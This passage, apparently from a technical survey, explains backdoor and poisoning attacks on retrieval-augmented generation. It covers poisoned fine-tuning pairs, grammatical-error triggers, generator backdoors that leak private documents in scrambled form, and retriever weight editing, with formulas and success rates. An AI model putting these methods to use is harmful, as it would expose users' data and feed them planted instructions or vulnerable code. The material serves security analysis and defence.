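The lack of known cases is weak evidence that retrievers are clean. A successful backdoor barely changes benchmark scores and passes file scans, so an operator would probably notice it only by investigating why a particular document ranked first for a bad answer. Most people would blame the document or the language model instead. But an attacker who can plant a document may not need to touch the retriever, since corpus poisoning alone often works, and that would be a good reason to choose the simpler method.

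### Backdoors in the generator

The generator in a RAG system often comes from outside as well, and attackers can poison its fine-tuning by similar routes. In two studies, attackers used this poisoning to steal private documents. They could query the finished system but couldn't touch its retriever or corpus.

In *Data Extraction Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Backdoors*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024) added poisoned examples to the generator's fine-tuning data. Each contained documents, a question and a trigger word, with a copy of the documents as the target answer. With 5% of the data poisoned, Gemma-2B-IT, a small open model from Google, reproduced the retrieved documents in 94.1% of attempts on average across four medical question sets. Simply instructing the same model to repeat its documents worked at most 1% of the time. The backdoor was less reliable in other tests,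 succeeding in only 30.6% of attempts with Llama-3.1-8B on one of the four sets.

Because filters can easily recognise text copied word for word, Chen and colleagues trained generators to output the documents in a scrambled form that the attacker can decode. Their attacker supplies the generator and controls its training, and so can use far more poisoned data, 40% by default. With an emoji as the trigger, the attack succeeded in 58% to 100% of attempts across three small models and three kinds of data. It still succeeded in at least 54% after further fine-tuning on clean examples.

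The attack's success rate of 86% to 88% on coding questions overstates its effect. An attempt counted as successful if the overlap between the output and the retrieved documents exceeded a set threshold. Generators with no backdoor passed the same threshold for 40% to 44% of coding questions, probably because a normal answer often repeats retrieved code. They passed it for 1% or less of medical and email questions.

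These attacks need no planted document, because the attacker wants the documents already in the corpus. But the attacker has to send queries containing the trigger, and each query exposes only the documents the retriever returns (three in Chen and colleagues' experiments). With a backdoored retriever, the attacker usually has to plant a document, but ordinary users can supply the trigger.

A generator backdoor of this kind also leaves evidence in the answer. A user who asks for the date of a golf tournament and gets scrambled text can see that something is wrong. Chen and colleagues had another language model check whether each response fitted the question, and the strongest checker caught every triggered output they tested. With a backdoored retriever, the generator writes a fluent answer to the question from the document it was given, so the same check would probably miss it.

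## How poisoned training pairs plant a hidden association

Training raises the score of whichever document is labelled positive, so an attacker who writes the label chooses which document the query's embedding moves towards. An attacker can also leave every label correct and hide a signal in the wording of the pairs. In tests of both methods, the second needed far more planted text and worked less often.

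### The pull of one false pair

This example uses the same query and temperature (0.1) as the earlier worked example. The correct document scores 0.60 and a closely related one scores 0.55. The attacker's document is about something else and scores 0.10, but the dataset labels it as the positive and the other two as negatives.

| Candidate | Label | Score | exp(score/t) | Share p | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
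| Attacker's document | Positive | 0.10 | 2.7 | 0.004 | −9.96 |
| Correct document | Negative | 0.60 | 403.4 | 0.620 | +6.20 |
| Related document | Negative | 0.55 | 244.7 | 0.376 | +3.76 |

The loss is about 5.48, compared with 0.50 when the labels were right. The gradient on the positive's score is 9.96, up from 3.96 and close to its maximum of 10. A false pair produces the same loss and gradient as a true pair that the retriever gets badly wrong, so training corrects both equally strongly.

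Suppose again that the program could move each score directly, by one hundredth of its gradient at each step:

| Step | Attacker's document | Correct document | Related document | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.550 | 5.48 |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.538 | 0.512 | 3.98 |
| 2 | 0.298 | 0.483 | 0.470 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.434 | 0.426 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 0.465 | 0.395 | 0.390 | 0.68 |

After four steps, the attacker's document ranks first and the pull on it has halved to 4.92. Real training adjusts the model's weights rather than the scores directly, so the number of steps here is a poor guide to real training, but the scores move in the same direction.

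The size of the initial pull depends on the temperature and on which negatives the developer keeps. At a temperature of 1, the false pair would pull only 1.2 times as hard as the clean one. A filter that discards negatives scoring well above the positive would drop both of the other documents here. Training would still pull the query towards the attacker's document, but this pair would no longer push the query away from the correct document.

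A single false pair mostly affects how the retriever handles one query. To attack a topic, the attacker pairs many differently worded queries about it with the same document. Because the queries share only their subject, training reduces the loss on all of them mainly by linking that subject to the document. The retriever then applies the association to questions that were never in the training data.

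### Why other queries barely move

Every query passes through the same weights, so it may seem surprising that poisoning one topic doesn't disturb the rest. A short approximation helps to explain it. If g is the gradient of the loss on the false pair with respect to the weights, and η is the size of the training step, the score of some other query q′ with the attacker's document a changes by about

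Δs(q′, a) ≈ −η · g · ∇s(q′, a)

where the second dot is an inner product over all the weights. The change is large if the two queries depend on the weights in similar ways, and close to zero if they don't. A question about fibre and a question about vitamin D probably activate much of the same machinery in the network. A question about a film director has less in common with either.

The clean pairs in the dataset also keep retrieval working normally for other queries. With in-batch negatives, the attacker's document becomes a negative for every clean query that shares a batch with a poisoned pair. In the earlier clean example, where the positive scored 0.60, an attacker's document scoring 0.10 would get a gradient of only +0.04, so training would barely lower its score. If the poisoned pairs raised its score for this query to 0.55, the gradient would be +2.68, and training would push the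 score back down. Even when the attacker's document isn't among the negatives, each clean pair pulls its own query towards the right document.

Without clean training to offset it, poisoning also harms retrieval on ordinary questions. In one test in *DisarmRAG* (2025), training a retriever directly to raise a cosine similarity, instead of with the contrastive loss, cut its recall on ordinary questions by as much as 77%. An operator would notice that immediately. An attacker who poisons a fine-tuning dataset avoids this problem because the victim also trains the retriever on clean pairs.

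### Why freezing the document encoder doesn't help

Poisoned pairs can plant the association even when the operator trains only the query encoder, which leaves the attacker's document vector unchanged. Under cosine similarity, a document ranks first for a query vector that points in the same direction as its own, unless another document shares that direction. Fine-tuning only has to train the query encoder to map queries on the chosen topic to that direction.

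With raw inner products the attacker has no such guarantee, because a short vector surrounded by longer ones may never get the highest score. In either case, freezing the document vectors gives the attacker a fixed target, since the clean pairs can move only the query vectors.

### A topic as the trigger

Clop and Teglia tested mislabelled pairs on GTE-large-en-v1.5, an English retriever, with its document encoder frozen. They used NFCorpus, which has 3,633 medical documents, and HotpotQA, which has more than five million documents on all subjects.

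In their scenario, the attacker gives the victim a fine-tuning dataset that mixes legitimate pairs with false ones, and a corpus containing a single malicious document. The false pairs match queries about the target topic with that document, which contains an instruction for the generator. The instruction was to invite the user to follow a link when the topic was Alzheimer's disease, and to advertise a food delivery service when it was nutrition. They chose the wording for its effect on the generator and relied on fine-tuning to get the document retrieved.

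On ordinary queries, the retriever performed about as well after poisoned fine-tuning as after clean fine-tuning. On NFCorpus, precision@1 (the share of queries for which the top result is relevant) was 0.48 before fine-tuning, 0.52 after clean fine-tuning, and 0.51 or 0.52 after poisoned fine-tuning, depending on the topic. On HotpotQA, it was 0.82 in every case. A developer who compared the retriever before and after fine-tuning would see an improvement and have no reason to suspect the data.

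On queries about the target topic, the planted document nearly always ranked first. Clop and Teglia compared this attack with one that poisoned only the corpus. In that attack, they added "a small set" of ChatGPT-written documents on the topic that contained the same kind of instruction.

| Topic and collection | Method | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | Corpus poisoning | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
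| | Backdoor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | Corpus poisoning | 0.17 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| | Backdoor | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | Corpus poisoning | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| | Backdoor | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | Corpus poisoning | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| | Backdoor | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Corpus poisoning worked much less well for nutrition than for Alzheimer's disease, while the backdoor was almost as effective. Queries about Alzheimer's disease contain the word "Alzheimer", which a planted document can match. Queries about nutrition share no such keyword, and a handful of documents can't resemble every question about food. Since the backdoor still worked there, the retriever seems to have learned to recognise the topic rather than a word.

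On NFCorpus, the hidden association put the planted document first for 97% of nutrition queries. For the other 3%, the association was too weak to bring the document into the top 20, so retrieving 20 documents instead of one didn't raise the backdoor's success rate.

Clop and Teglia then passed the retrieved documents to three generators and counted how often the answer contained the attacker's link or advertisement.

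| Topic and collection | Generator | Backdoor, k = 3 | Backdoor, k = 10 | Corpus poisoning, k = 3 | Corpus poisoning, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | Vicuna | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| | Llama-3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | Vicuna | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| | Llama-3 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
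| | Mistral | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.78 |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | Vicuna | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| | Llama-3 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| | Mistral | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Nutrition, HotpotQA | Vicuna | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| | Llama-3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| | Mistral | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

With corpus poisoning and k = 10, Llama-3's rates equal the retrieval rates, so it followed the planted instruction practically every time it received one. Retrieval was limiting the attack, and the backdoor removed that limit.

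Vicuna was harder to steer. For Alzheimer's queries on NFCorpus, the backdoor's success fell from 0.75 with three documents to 0.17 with ten, slightly below corpus poisoning. The backdoor supplied only one malicious document however many the system retrieved, so a longer list diluted it. All three generators followed the instructions more often here than in Clop and Teglia's separate tests of them. The researchers think this is because the instructions now fitted the subject of the question.

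Clop and Teglia don't state how many false pairs they used, so we can't tell from their experiment how much poison an attacker needs. They tested only one retriever; they expected others to behave similarly but left that for later work. Their comparison with corpus poisoning also favours the backdoor somewhat, because they didn't tune the planted documents to the retriever, and stronger corpus attacks exist.

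### Correctly labelled pairs with bad grammar

Long and colleagues planted a backdoor in a retriever without using any wrong labels. They took ordinary question-passage pairs and introduced grammatical errors into both the question and the passage that answers it. For example, "Who starred in the film?" might become "Who starring in the film?", and the passage would get similar mistakes. The passage still answers the question, but a retriever trained on enough of these pairs also learns to associate ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages.

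After training, the attacker adds unrelated passages with writing errors to the corpus. A user whose query contains a mistake may then get the attacker's text, while other users get normal results. This is called *clean-label poisoning* because the labels remain correct.

Long and colleagues used the same kind of retriever and the same 21 million Wikipedia passages as Karpukhin and colleagues. They took 27 types of error, such as wrong articles, verb forms and prepositions, from a collection of essays by learners of English, and roughly matched how often each occurred there. They altered 20% of the training pairs. For the planted text, they added errors to 10,000 randomly chosen passages, or 0.048% of the corpus. The table gives the results for the top five passages, in percent.

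| Question set | Accuracy, clean retriever | Accuracy, backdoored retriever | ASR, correct questions | ASR, flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuratedTREC | 69.9 | 68.9 | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| WebQuestions | 59.5 | 59.7 | 0.3 | 12.5 |
| Natural Questions | 68.5 | 67.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| TriviaQA | 70.5 | 71.1 | 0.8 | 41.9 |
| SQuAD | 33.5 | 34.1 | 1.5 | 52.2 |

The backdoor is hard to notice on correctly written questions, because the poisoned retriever's accuracy stays within about one point of the clean retriever's. On flawed questions, the attack's success varies widely by dataset. For SQuAD, an attacker's passage reached the top five for 52.2% of flawed questions, while a passage containing the answer did for only 23.0%. For CuratedTREC, an attacker's passage reached the top five less than 10% of the time.

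For the main experiment, Long and colleagues don't report how often the clean retriever returned flawed passages for flawed questions, so some of the attack's success might have occurred without poisoning. They did make this comparison for a second retriever, Contriever. The clean version returned an attacker's passage in the top five for 1.6% of flawed questions, and the backdoored version did so for 8.9%. Poisoning therefore made a difference, but a smaller one than most of the figures in the table suggest. The backdoor was also easier to notice in Contriever, because recall in the top 100 on correct questions fell from 81.5% to 76.9%.

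It's unclear how often real users would set off this backdoor. The researchers themselves generated the errors in the test questions, and their evidence that mistakes are common comes from figures on emails and social media posts, not search queries.

The planted passages don't have to resemble Wikipedia. In a smaller test with 210,000 passages, 100 of them the attacker's, Long and colleagues replaced the planted encyclopedia text with film reviews, and the top-25 success rate rose from 11.8% to 14.5%. The retriever had learned to match errors, and a passage's topic had little effect on whether it was retrieved.

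### Why hard negatives strengthen the backdoor

The attacker supplies the data, but the victim decides how to choose negatives, and this choice changed the success rate more than anything else Long and colleagues varied. On WebQuestions they trained retrievers with different mixtures of in-batch negatives and hard negatives found with BM25. In two of the runs they also removed all the poisoned passages from the in-batch negatives. These are the top-five success rates, in percent:

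| Negatives per question | Poisoned passages among the in-batch negatives | ASR, correct questions | ASR, flawed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 127 in-batch | Kept | 0.10 | 3.45 |
| 127 in-batch | Removed | 1.03 | 8.42 |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | Kept | 0.25 | 10.33 |
| 63 in-batch, 64 hard | Removed | 7.19 | 50.10 |
| 128 hard | No in-batch negatives | 14.47 | 59.94 |

A simplified version of the score makes the pattern easier to understand. Let e be 1 for a text with errors and 0 for a text without them, and suppose that

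s(q, d) = r(q, d) + m · e(q) · e(d)

where r is the ordinary relevance score and m is a bonus that applies only when the query and the document both contain errors. The attacker wants training to increase m. For a poisoned pair, the gradient of the contrastive loss with respect to m is

∂L/∂m = −(1/t) · Σ p(d), summed over the candidates without errors

So only error-free negatives make m grow, and they do so in proportion to their shares. Suppose the question and the positive in the original clean example both contained errors. If neither negative contained errors, the gradient on m would be −3.96. If the hard negative also contained errors, the gradient would be −0.30, because the bonus would no longer help separate the positive from the hard negative, its main competitor.

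BM25 hard negatives are ideal for the attacker. They come almost entirely from unaltered text, so they rarely contain the planted errors, and they resemble the question closely enough to take large shares of the softmax probability. The errors are then an easy way to tell the positive from the negatives.

With 20% of the pairs poisoned, about 25 of the 127 in-batch negatives contain errors. Training pushes these passages away from flawed questions, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants. Long and colleagues offer this explanation, and their test supports it. Removing the poisoned passages from the mixed setting raised the attack's success rate from 10.33% to 50.10%. With only in-batch negatives, the same removal raised it only to 8.42%. Most in-batch negatives are also about another subject, so the retriever can reject them without using the errors. The attack seems to need some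 hard negatives and no negatives that contain errors.

The same mechanism explains the results for correct questions. When a correctly written question has flawed passages among its negatives, the retriever learns not to favour passages with errors unless the question has them too. With only hard negatives, it rarely learns this. The retriever with the strongest backdoor therefore also returned an attacker's passage for about one in seven correct questions, often enough for users to notice. Mixing both kinds of negatives weakens the attack but hides it much better.

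This matters because some developers train without in-batch negatives, as Babakhin and colleagues did for llama-embed-nemotron-8b. Their model may not be as vulnerable as the retrievers in this experiment, since it is far larger and had different training data.

### Wrong labels compared with correct ones

Mislabelled pairs gave the attacker much more control. Clop and Teglia could choose one document and one topic, and the document came first for at least 97% of the queries. Long and colleagues planted 10,000 passages and counted a success if any one of them reached the top five. An attacker with a single message would have to put it in many passages or accept a lower success rate.

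Poisoned pairs are harder to detect when they are correctly labelled. If a question about vitamins were paired with an unrelated document containing an instruction, any reader could see the mismatch, and the same document would appear as the positive for many different questions. A reader checking a pair from Long and colleagues' dataset would find a clumsy question and a clumsy passage that answers it, and a program that checks whether the positive is relevant should accept the pair.

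The two methods also differ in what the retriever associates with the trigger. In Clop and Teglia's attack, it is the vector of one document, which the attacker must write before training. In Long and colleagues' attack, it is the presence of mistakes, which any text can contain. The attacker can therefore choose what text to plant months after training, and only needs to add mistakes to it.

### How much poison an attacker needs

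Twenty percent is a large share to poison. In Natural Questions, which has 58,900 training questions, it means altering about 11,800 pairs. An attacker who publishes a whole dataset can poison any share of it, but that share falls once the victim mixes in other data. In a bundle of 1.6 million pairs, the attacker would have to alter 320,000 to reach 20%.

Long and colleagues tried other shares on WebQuestions, from 5% to 50%. Success generally rose with the share, except between 15% and 30%, and was highest at 50%. The rise may have been uneven because a larger share also puts more flawed passages among the in-batch negatives. 20% isn't a minimum, and the smallest share that works is unknown because they didn't test below 5%.

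The share of training pairs that are poisoned may also be the wrong measure, because success may depend on their number. If Long and colleagues trained a separate retriever for each question set, then 20% meant about 220 poisoned pairs for CuratedTREC and 14,000 for SQuAD. In that case, the success rates in their main results rise with the number of poisoned pairs. But the number can't fully explain the differences, because success was more than twice as high on TriviaQA as on Natural Questions, which is almost the same size.

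Researchers have studied the question more carefully for language models that generate text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on every model with 250, although the largest model saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

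The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is more relevant to retrievers. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

This is a good reason to take a poisoned retriever dataset seriously even when the bad pairs are a tiny percentage of it. But it doesn't mean that 250 pairs would be enough. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' main experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, many times the length of a question and a 100-word passage. Their models also learned with a different loss from a retriever's. And their attack only had to make the output break down, while a poisoned retriever has to rank one document above every competitor in the collection.

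How much clean data weakens the association also depends on the trigger. A rare phrase appears only in poisoned pairs, so adding clean pairs does little to weaken its association. A topic such as nutrition also appears in clean pairs, which train the model to match queries on that topic with genuine answers. For a topic trigger, the relevant ratio may therefore be the number of false pairs to the number of clean pairs on the same topic. If the training data contained fifty false pairs about nutrition, 200 clean pairs about nutrition would then count against them, but 100,000 pairs about films would not. Neither Clop and Teglia nor Long and colleagues tested this.

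The way poisoned samples are spread across batches may also matter. When Souly and colleagues packed more poisoned samples into each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poison. Retrievers usually train in large batches, so one pass over a small dataset takes few steps, about 39 for 5,000 pairs in batches of 128.

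The closest evidence for contrastive training comes from images. Carlini and colleagues attacked CLIP by altering only 1,000 of 400 million images. The survey *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reports that Carlini and Terzis also planted backdoors in contrastive models with less than 0.1% of the training data. These results suggest that attacks on contrastive training don't need to poison a large share of the data. But the models learned from images, mostly during pretraining, so we can't use these percentages to predict what would happen when a text retriever is fine-tuned.

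In a specialist dataset of 5,000 pairs, 250 poisoned pairs would make up 5%, the lowest share Long and colleagues tried, but in a bundle of 1.6 million pairs they would make up only about 0.016%.

### Whether poisoning the corpus is easier

Clop and Teglia acknowledge that their backdoor is harder to carry out than corpus poisoning, because the victim has to fine-tune on the attacker's data. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) call the assumption that an attacker can modify the retriever "often unrealistic", especially when a system uses a closed or publicly trusted model. They tested only attacks on the corpus.

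The objection is strong for an organisation that uses a hosted retriever unchanged, but weaker for one that fine-tunes, since outside data can enter that process in several ways. Even then, the attacker usually has to both poison the training pairs and get a document into the corpus. In Clop and Teglia's scenario, one download does both, because the victim also takes the corpus from the attacker. This is convenient for an experiment, but unusual for a company that searches its own files.

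Corpus poisoning needs only the second of these steps, but its basic form isn't very reliable. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested 13 attacks, including PoisonedRAG, in which the attacker plants several false texts written for one particular question. Without access to the retriever, PoisonedRAG produced the attacker's answer for 62% of the target questions on Natural Questions. The rate fell to 11% when the researchers added more texts containing the correct answer to the collection, and to 3% when they added even more, because genuine texts displaced the planted ones in the results. The most resilient of the 13 attacks still succeeded on 20% of the questions with the largest version of the collection.

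A planted text is retrieved much more often when part of it is chosen to match the target question. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) first planted a bare instruction in 11 standard collections, and it never reached the top five. They then put a short string in front of it, chosen to raise its similarity to one target question. With a string of at most ten words or word fragments, a single planted text reached the top five almost every time in seven of the collections. In the two hardest collections, a string of about 15 typically gave success rates above 80%. The attacker needed to be able to send text to the same embedding model, but didn't need access to the retriever's weights or the other documents. The attack cost as little as $0.21 per target question.

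An attacker can therefore do better than the ASR@1 of 0.06 to 0.63 that Clop and Teglia report for corpus poisoning. When the attacker wants to change the answer to one known question, Chang and colleagues' method succeeds almost as often as a backdoor and doesn't require the victim to train anything.

This method has limits that a backdoor doesn't share. Chang and colleagues built a separate text for each question, so the attacker has to predict what people will ask. The attacker also has to know or guess which embedding model the system uses. On a set of financial questions, strings built for the smallest Qwen3 retriever worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although strings built for OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. The method also worked less well when the collection already held documents very close to the question.

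Even the first of these limits isn't absolute, because an attacker can target a topic without a backdoor. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes GASLITE, a corpus attack that plants very few passages, tuned so that the retriever returns them for a whole group of questions about one concept.

A backdoored retriever can also rank an ordinary-looking document first, with no strange string in its text. The attacker doesn't have to write text that scores higher on similarity than each genuine document, because training has already moved the query toward the malicious one. That should make a backdoor less sensitive to the extra correct documents that defeated PoisonedRAG. The backdoor did reach an ASR@1 of at least 0.98 among HotpotQA's five million documents, but Clop and Teglia didn't test it on collections with extra correct documents added. If an operator deletes the malicious document, the query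 encoder still maps questions about the topic to the same place, and the attacker can plant another document there.

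## Retrievers compromised before they are downloaded

Poisoned training pairs work only if the victim fine-tunes on them, and the victim chooses the training settings. In Long and colleagues' experiment, changing only the negatives raised the success rate on flawed questions from about 3% to 60%. An attacker who instead trains the retriever and publishes the finished checkpoint can pick settings that favour the backdoor, check the benchmark scores, and start again if something looks wrong. The victim only has to download the model and index documents with it.

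The attacker can also write the goal of the attack into the training objective:

L = L_clean + λ · L_attack

L_clean is the contrastive loss on correctly labelled pairs, which keeps normal retrieval working. L_attack is a loss that falls when the retriever returns what the attacker wants for queries that contain the trigger. The positive number λ sets the weight of L_attack. The two losses needn't conflict much, because the network can learn to respond differently when the trigger is present.

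Mixing poisoned pairs into an ordinary dataset has a similar effect. If they make up a share p of the data and every pair counts equally, the average loss is (1 − p) · L_clean + p · L_attack. Training then moves the model's weights in the same direction as with λ = p/(1 − p), so a share of 9.1% corresponds to a λ of 0.1. But an attacker who writes the loss can raise λ without producing more pairs.

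Researchers have tried two ways of building a compromised retriever. The first is to train it on clean and malicious examples together. Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *TrojanRAG*, did this for question answering, Li and colleagues for code search, and *Backdoor in the Loop* for search agents. The second is to edit the weights of a finished retriever, as in *DisarmRAG* and in CAREAttack, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems*.

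| Study | Method | What sets off the attack | What the attacker adds to the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Joint training | Letter strings or stock phrases | Five false texts per poisoned question |
| Li and colleagues | Joint training | A common word in the request | Ten pieces of vulnerable code |
| *DisarmRAG* | Weight editing | Questions chosen in advance | False texts and an instruction to the generator |
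| Liu and colleagues | Weight editing | Questions chosen in advance | False passages, unless suitable ones are already there |
| *Backdoor in the Loop* | Joint training | A word or symbol in the question | Nothing |

In each study, the team that designed the attack also measured it.

### False answers to whole types of question

Cheng and colleagues linked each type of question to one false answer. When the trigger was present, "who" questions led to "Jordan", "where" questions to "China" and "when" questions to "2024". The trigger was either a meaningless string of letters that the attacker adds to their own queries or an everyday opening such as "Can you tell me", which users type without knowing what it does.

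For each poisoned question, GPT-4 wrote five short texts supporting the false answer. These texts served as the positives in training and were also added to the corpus. The poisoned questions made up 2.0% of the training questions for Natural Questions and 6.2% for WebQuestions, which is a much smaller set. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the attacker's choice.

| Generator | Natural Questions: no attack | Letters | Phrase | HotpotQA: no attack | Letters | Phrase |
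|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5.0 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 4.3 | 75.0 | 60.9 |
| Llama 2 | 1.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 1.2 | 78.1 | 64.8 |
| ChatGLM | 57.0 | 83.5 | 83.5 | 6.3 | 75.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemma | 2.5 | 76.5 | 86.0 | 4.7 | 74.2 | 62.1 |

These results don't show how much the backdoor contributed, because the system in the "no attack" columns had both a clean retriever and a clean corpus. Five texts written for one question might rank highly even with a clean retriever. A fair test would keep the planted texts and change only the retriever, much as Clop and Teglia did when they compared their backdoor with corpus poisoning. The 57% for ChatGLM with no attack is also odd, and the paper doesn't explain it.

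On normal Natural Questions queries, accuracy was between 6.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher than with the clean retriever, depending on the trigger and the generator. A developer might notice a drop of six points. Asking the generator to reason step by step gave no protection. With letters as the trigger, it raised the attack's success on Vicuna from 90.0% to 96.5%.

Cheng and colleagues also used retrieved texts to get generators to answer harmful requests. GPT-4 judged 29% to 92% of the answers harmful when the attacker's triggers were present, compared with less than 10% when the researchers asked the models directly. But for this test they planted about 2.5 million texts in a database that had held 990,000. No outsider could add that many texts to someone else's database, so the result applies only to an attacker who supplies both the retriever and the database.

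The four generators in the table date from 2023 and early 2024, and each has about seven billion parameters. The pattern was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are also old. The link between trigger and document doesn't depend on the generator, so it may well carry over to newer systems, but the answer rates may not. A better generator might reject a text that names Jordan as the answer to every question.

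### Vulnerable code from an ordinary request

Li and colleagues built a backdoor that links a common word in the programmer's request ("given", "file" or "get") to a rare variable name in the code. After training, the retriever returns code containing the name when a request contains the word. The attacker then puts that name into a few pieces of vulnerable code and publishes them where the victim collects examples.

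They trained CodeBERT, a 2020 model for code and text, on about 412,000 Python functions paired with their descriptions. Whenever a description contained the chosen word, they replaced one variable name in its function with the trigger name. Each description still had its own function as the positive, so the labels stayed correct, as in Long and colleagues' attack using grammatical errors. The three words appear in 6% to 8% of the test requests. If they are as common in the training data as in the test requests, the attacker altered roughly 26,000 to 33,000 pairs for each word.

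The choice of variable to replace made a large difference. When the researchers replaced the name whose removal changed the function's embedding the most, planted code reached the top five for 50.0% of requests containing "file". When they replaced a name similar to the trigger, the rate was 16.5%. The contrastive loss may explain the difference. If the altered function still matches its description well, the loss is already small, and training does little to teach the retriever the trigger. If the alteration damages the match, learning the trigger becomes the easiest way to restore it.

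In the main test, they planted ten pieces of vulnerable code among about 22,000 functions. They tried the attack with and without knowledge of the collection. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, judged whether the generated code was vulnerable. All figures are percentages.

| Word | Attacker knows the collection | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | ASR@10 | Vulnerable code, GPT-4o | Vulnerable code, DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
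| given | Yes | 10.8 | 36.6 | 51.2 | 36.0 | 36.3 |
| given | No | 16.4 | 51.3 | 66.1 | 41.4 | 38.7 |
| file | Yes | 17.6 | 50.0 | 63.7 | 39.3 | 42.2 |
| file | No | 12.8 | 39.4 | 55.8 | 29.5 | 24.4 |
| get | Yes | 11.8 | 38.6 | 51.2 | 33.9 | 32.4 |
| get | No | 11.0 | 42.1 | 53.5 | 29.5 | 32.9 |

The paper's introduction attributes the headline rate of 51.29% to an attacker who knows the collection, but the results list it for one who doesn't. Knowing the collection helped with "file" but made little consistent difference otherwise. The number of planted pieces mattered more. For "file", when the attacker knew the collection, a single planted piece reached the top five for 12.2% of requests, and at least one of 100 pieces did so for 82.7%.

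Comparing the new attack with no attack overstates its effect on the finished code. With no attack, the judge found vulnerabilities in 17.6% of GPT-4o's code and 7.6% of DeepSeek-R1's. Li and colleagues also tested an older attack, BadCode, which got planted code into the top ten for at most 4% of requests. Under BadCode, the judge still found vulnerabilities in 21% to 26% of GPT-4o's code and 18% to 23% of DeepSeek-R1's, so something other than the planted code must have raised those rates. Compared with BadCode, the new attack added about 5 to 21 percentage points for GPT-4o and 4 to 20 for DeepSeek-R1.

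The judge's errors make the size of the increase in vulnerable code more uncertain. On 100 samples that two experienced programmers also reviewed, it flagged 71.2% of the vulnerable ones and 22.9% of the safe ones. These rates imply that it flagged 48 of the 100, although the main results give 29.5% for the same setting. The increase itself is probably real, since it appears for all three words and both generators.

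The backdoored retrievers scored slightly higher than the clean one on requests without the chosen word, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.657 to 0.669 compared with 0.614. A developer who tested one would probably take it for an improvement. The researchers tested only one retriever and one programming language, and current code retrievers are much larger than CodeBERT. They have published their code and poisoned models, so other teams can check the results.

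### Editing the weights

Joint training needs a large set of clean pairs to keep normal retrieval working. An attacker who downloads someone else's retriever often can't get the data it was trained on. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to edit the weights instead, using only the target questions, the passages to promote and the passages that compete with them.

A simplified case shows how an edit can affect one query and leave most others alone. Take a single layer with weight matrix W. For the target query, the layer receives the vector k and produces Wk, but the attacker wants it to produce v. The smallest change to W that achieves this, measured by the sum of the squared changes to its entries, is

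ΔW = (v − Wk) · kᵀ ÷ (k · k)

For another query, the layer receives a different vector k′, and its output changes by

ΔW · k′ = (v − Wk) · (k · k′) ÷ (k · k)

If k · k′ is 5% of k · k, the other query's output moves 5% as far as the target's. If the two vectors are at right angles, the other query's output doesn't move. Researchers call the method closed-form editing because the attacker can calculate this change in one step, without a training run.

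The same formula shows why editing many queries at once is harder. If two target queries produce similar vectors at this layer but need different outputs, a change made for one disturbs the other. Liu and colleagues therefore look for these conflicts, divide the targets into groups with few of them, and remove the conflicting parts when they combine the edits. A short calibration stage then brings the results for other queries closer to normal.

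They edited two retrievers in current use, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3, and attacked 100 questions in each of three collections. The edits changed about a tenth as many parameters as a LoRA adapter would. The table gives the average number of malicious passages among the top five results.

| Collection | Before editing | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.65 | 4.93 |
| MS MARCO | 1.87 | 4.84 |
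| HotpotQA | 4.72 | 5.00 |

Even before the edit, about two to five of the five retrieved passages were malicious. On HotpotQA, almost all of them were, so an attacker who could plant passages had little need to edit the model. The edit mattered more on the other two collections, where it removed nearly every competing passage. A generator might detect a conflict between two false passages and three others, but it has no other passages to compare them with when all five are false.

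The attacker in this study may also be the company that runs the system. Liu and colleagues give the example of an online shop that edits its own retriever to promote certain products. The shop has all the access the attack requires, and those products' pages can serve as the promoted passages.

### Getting past a generator that checks

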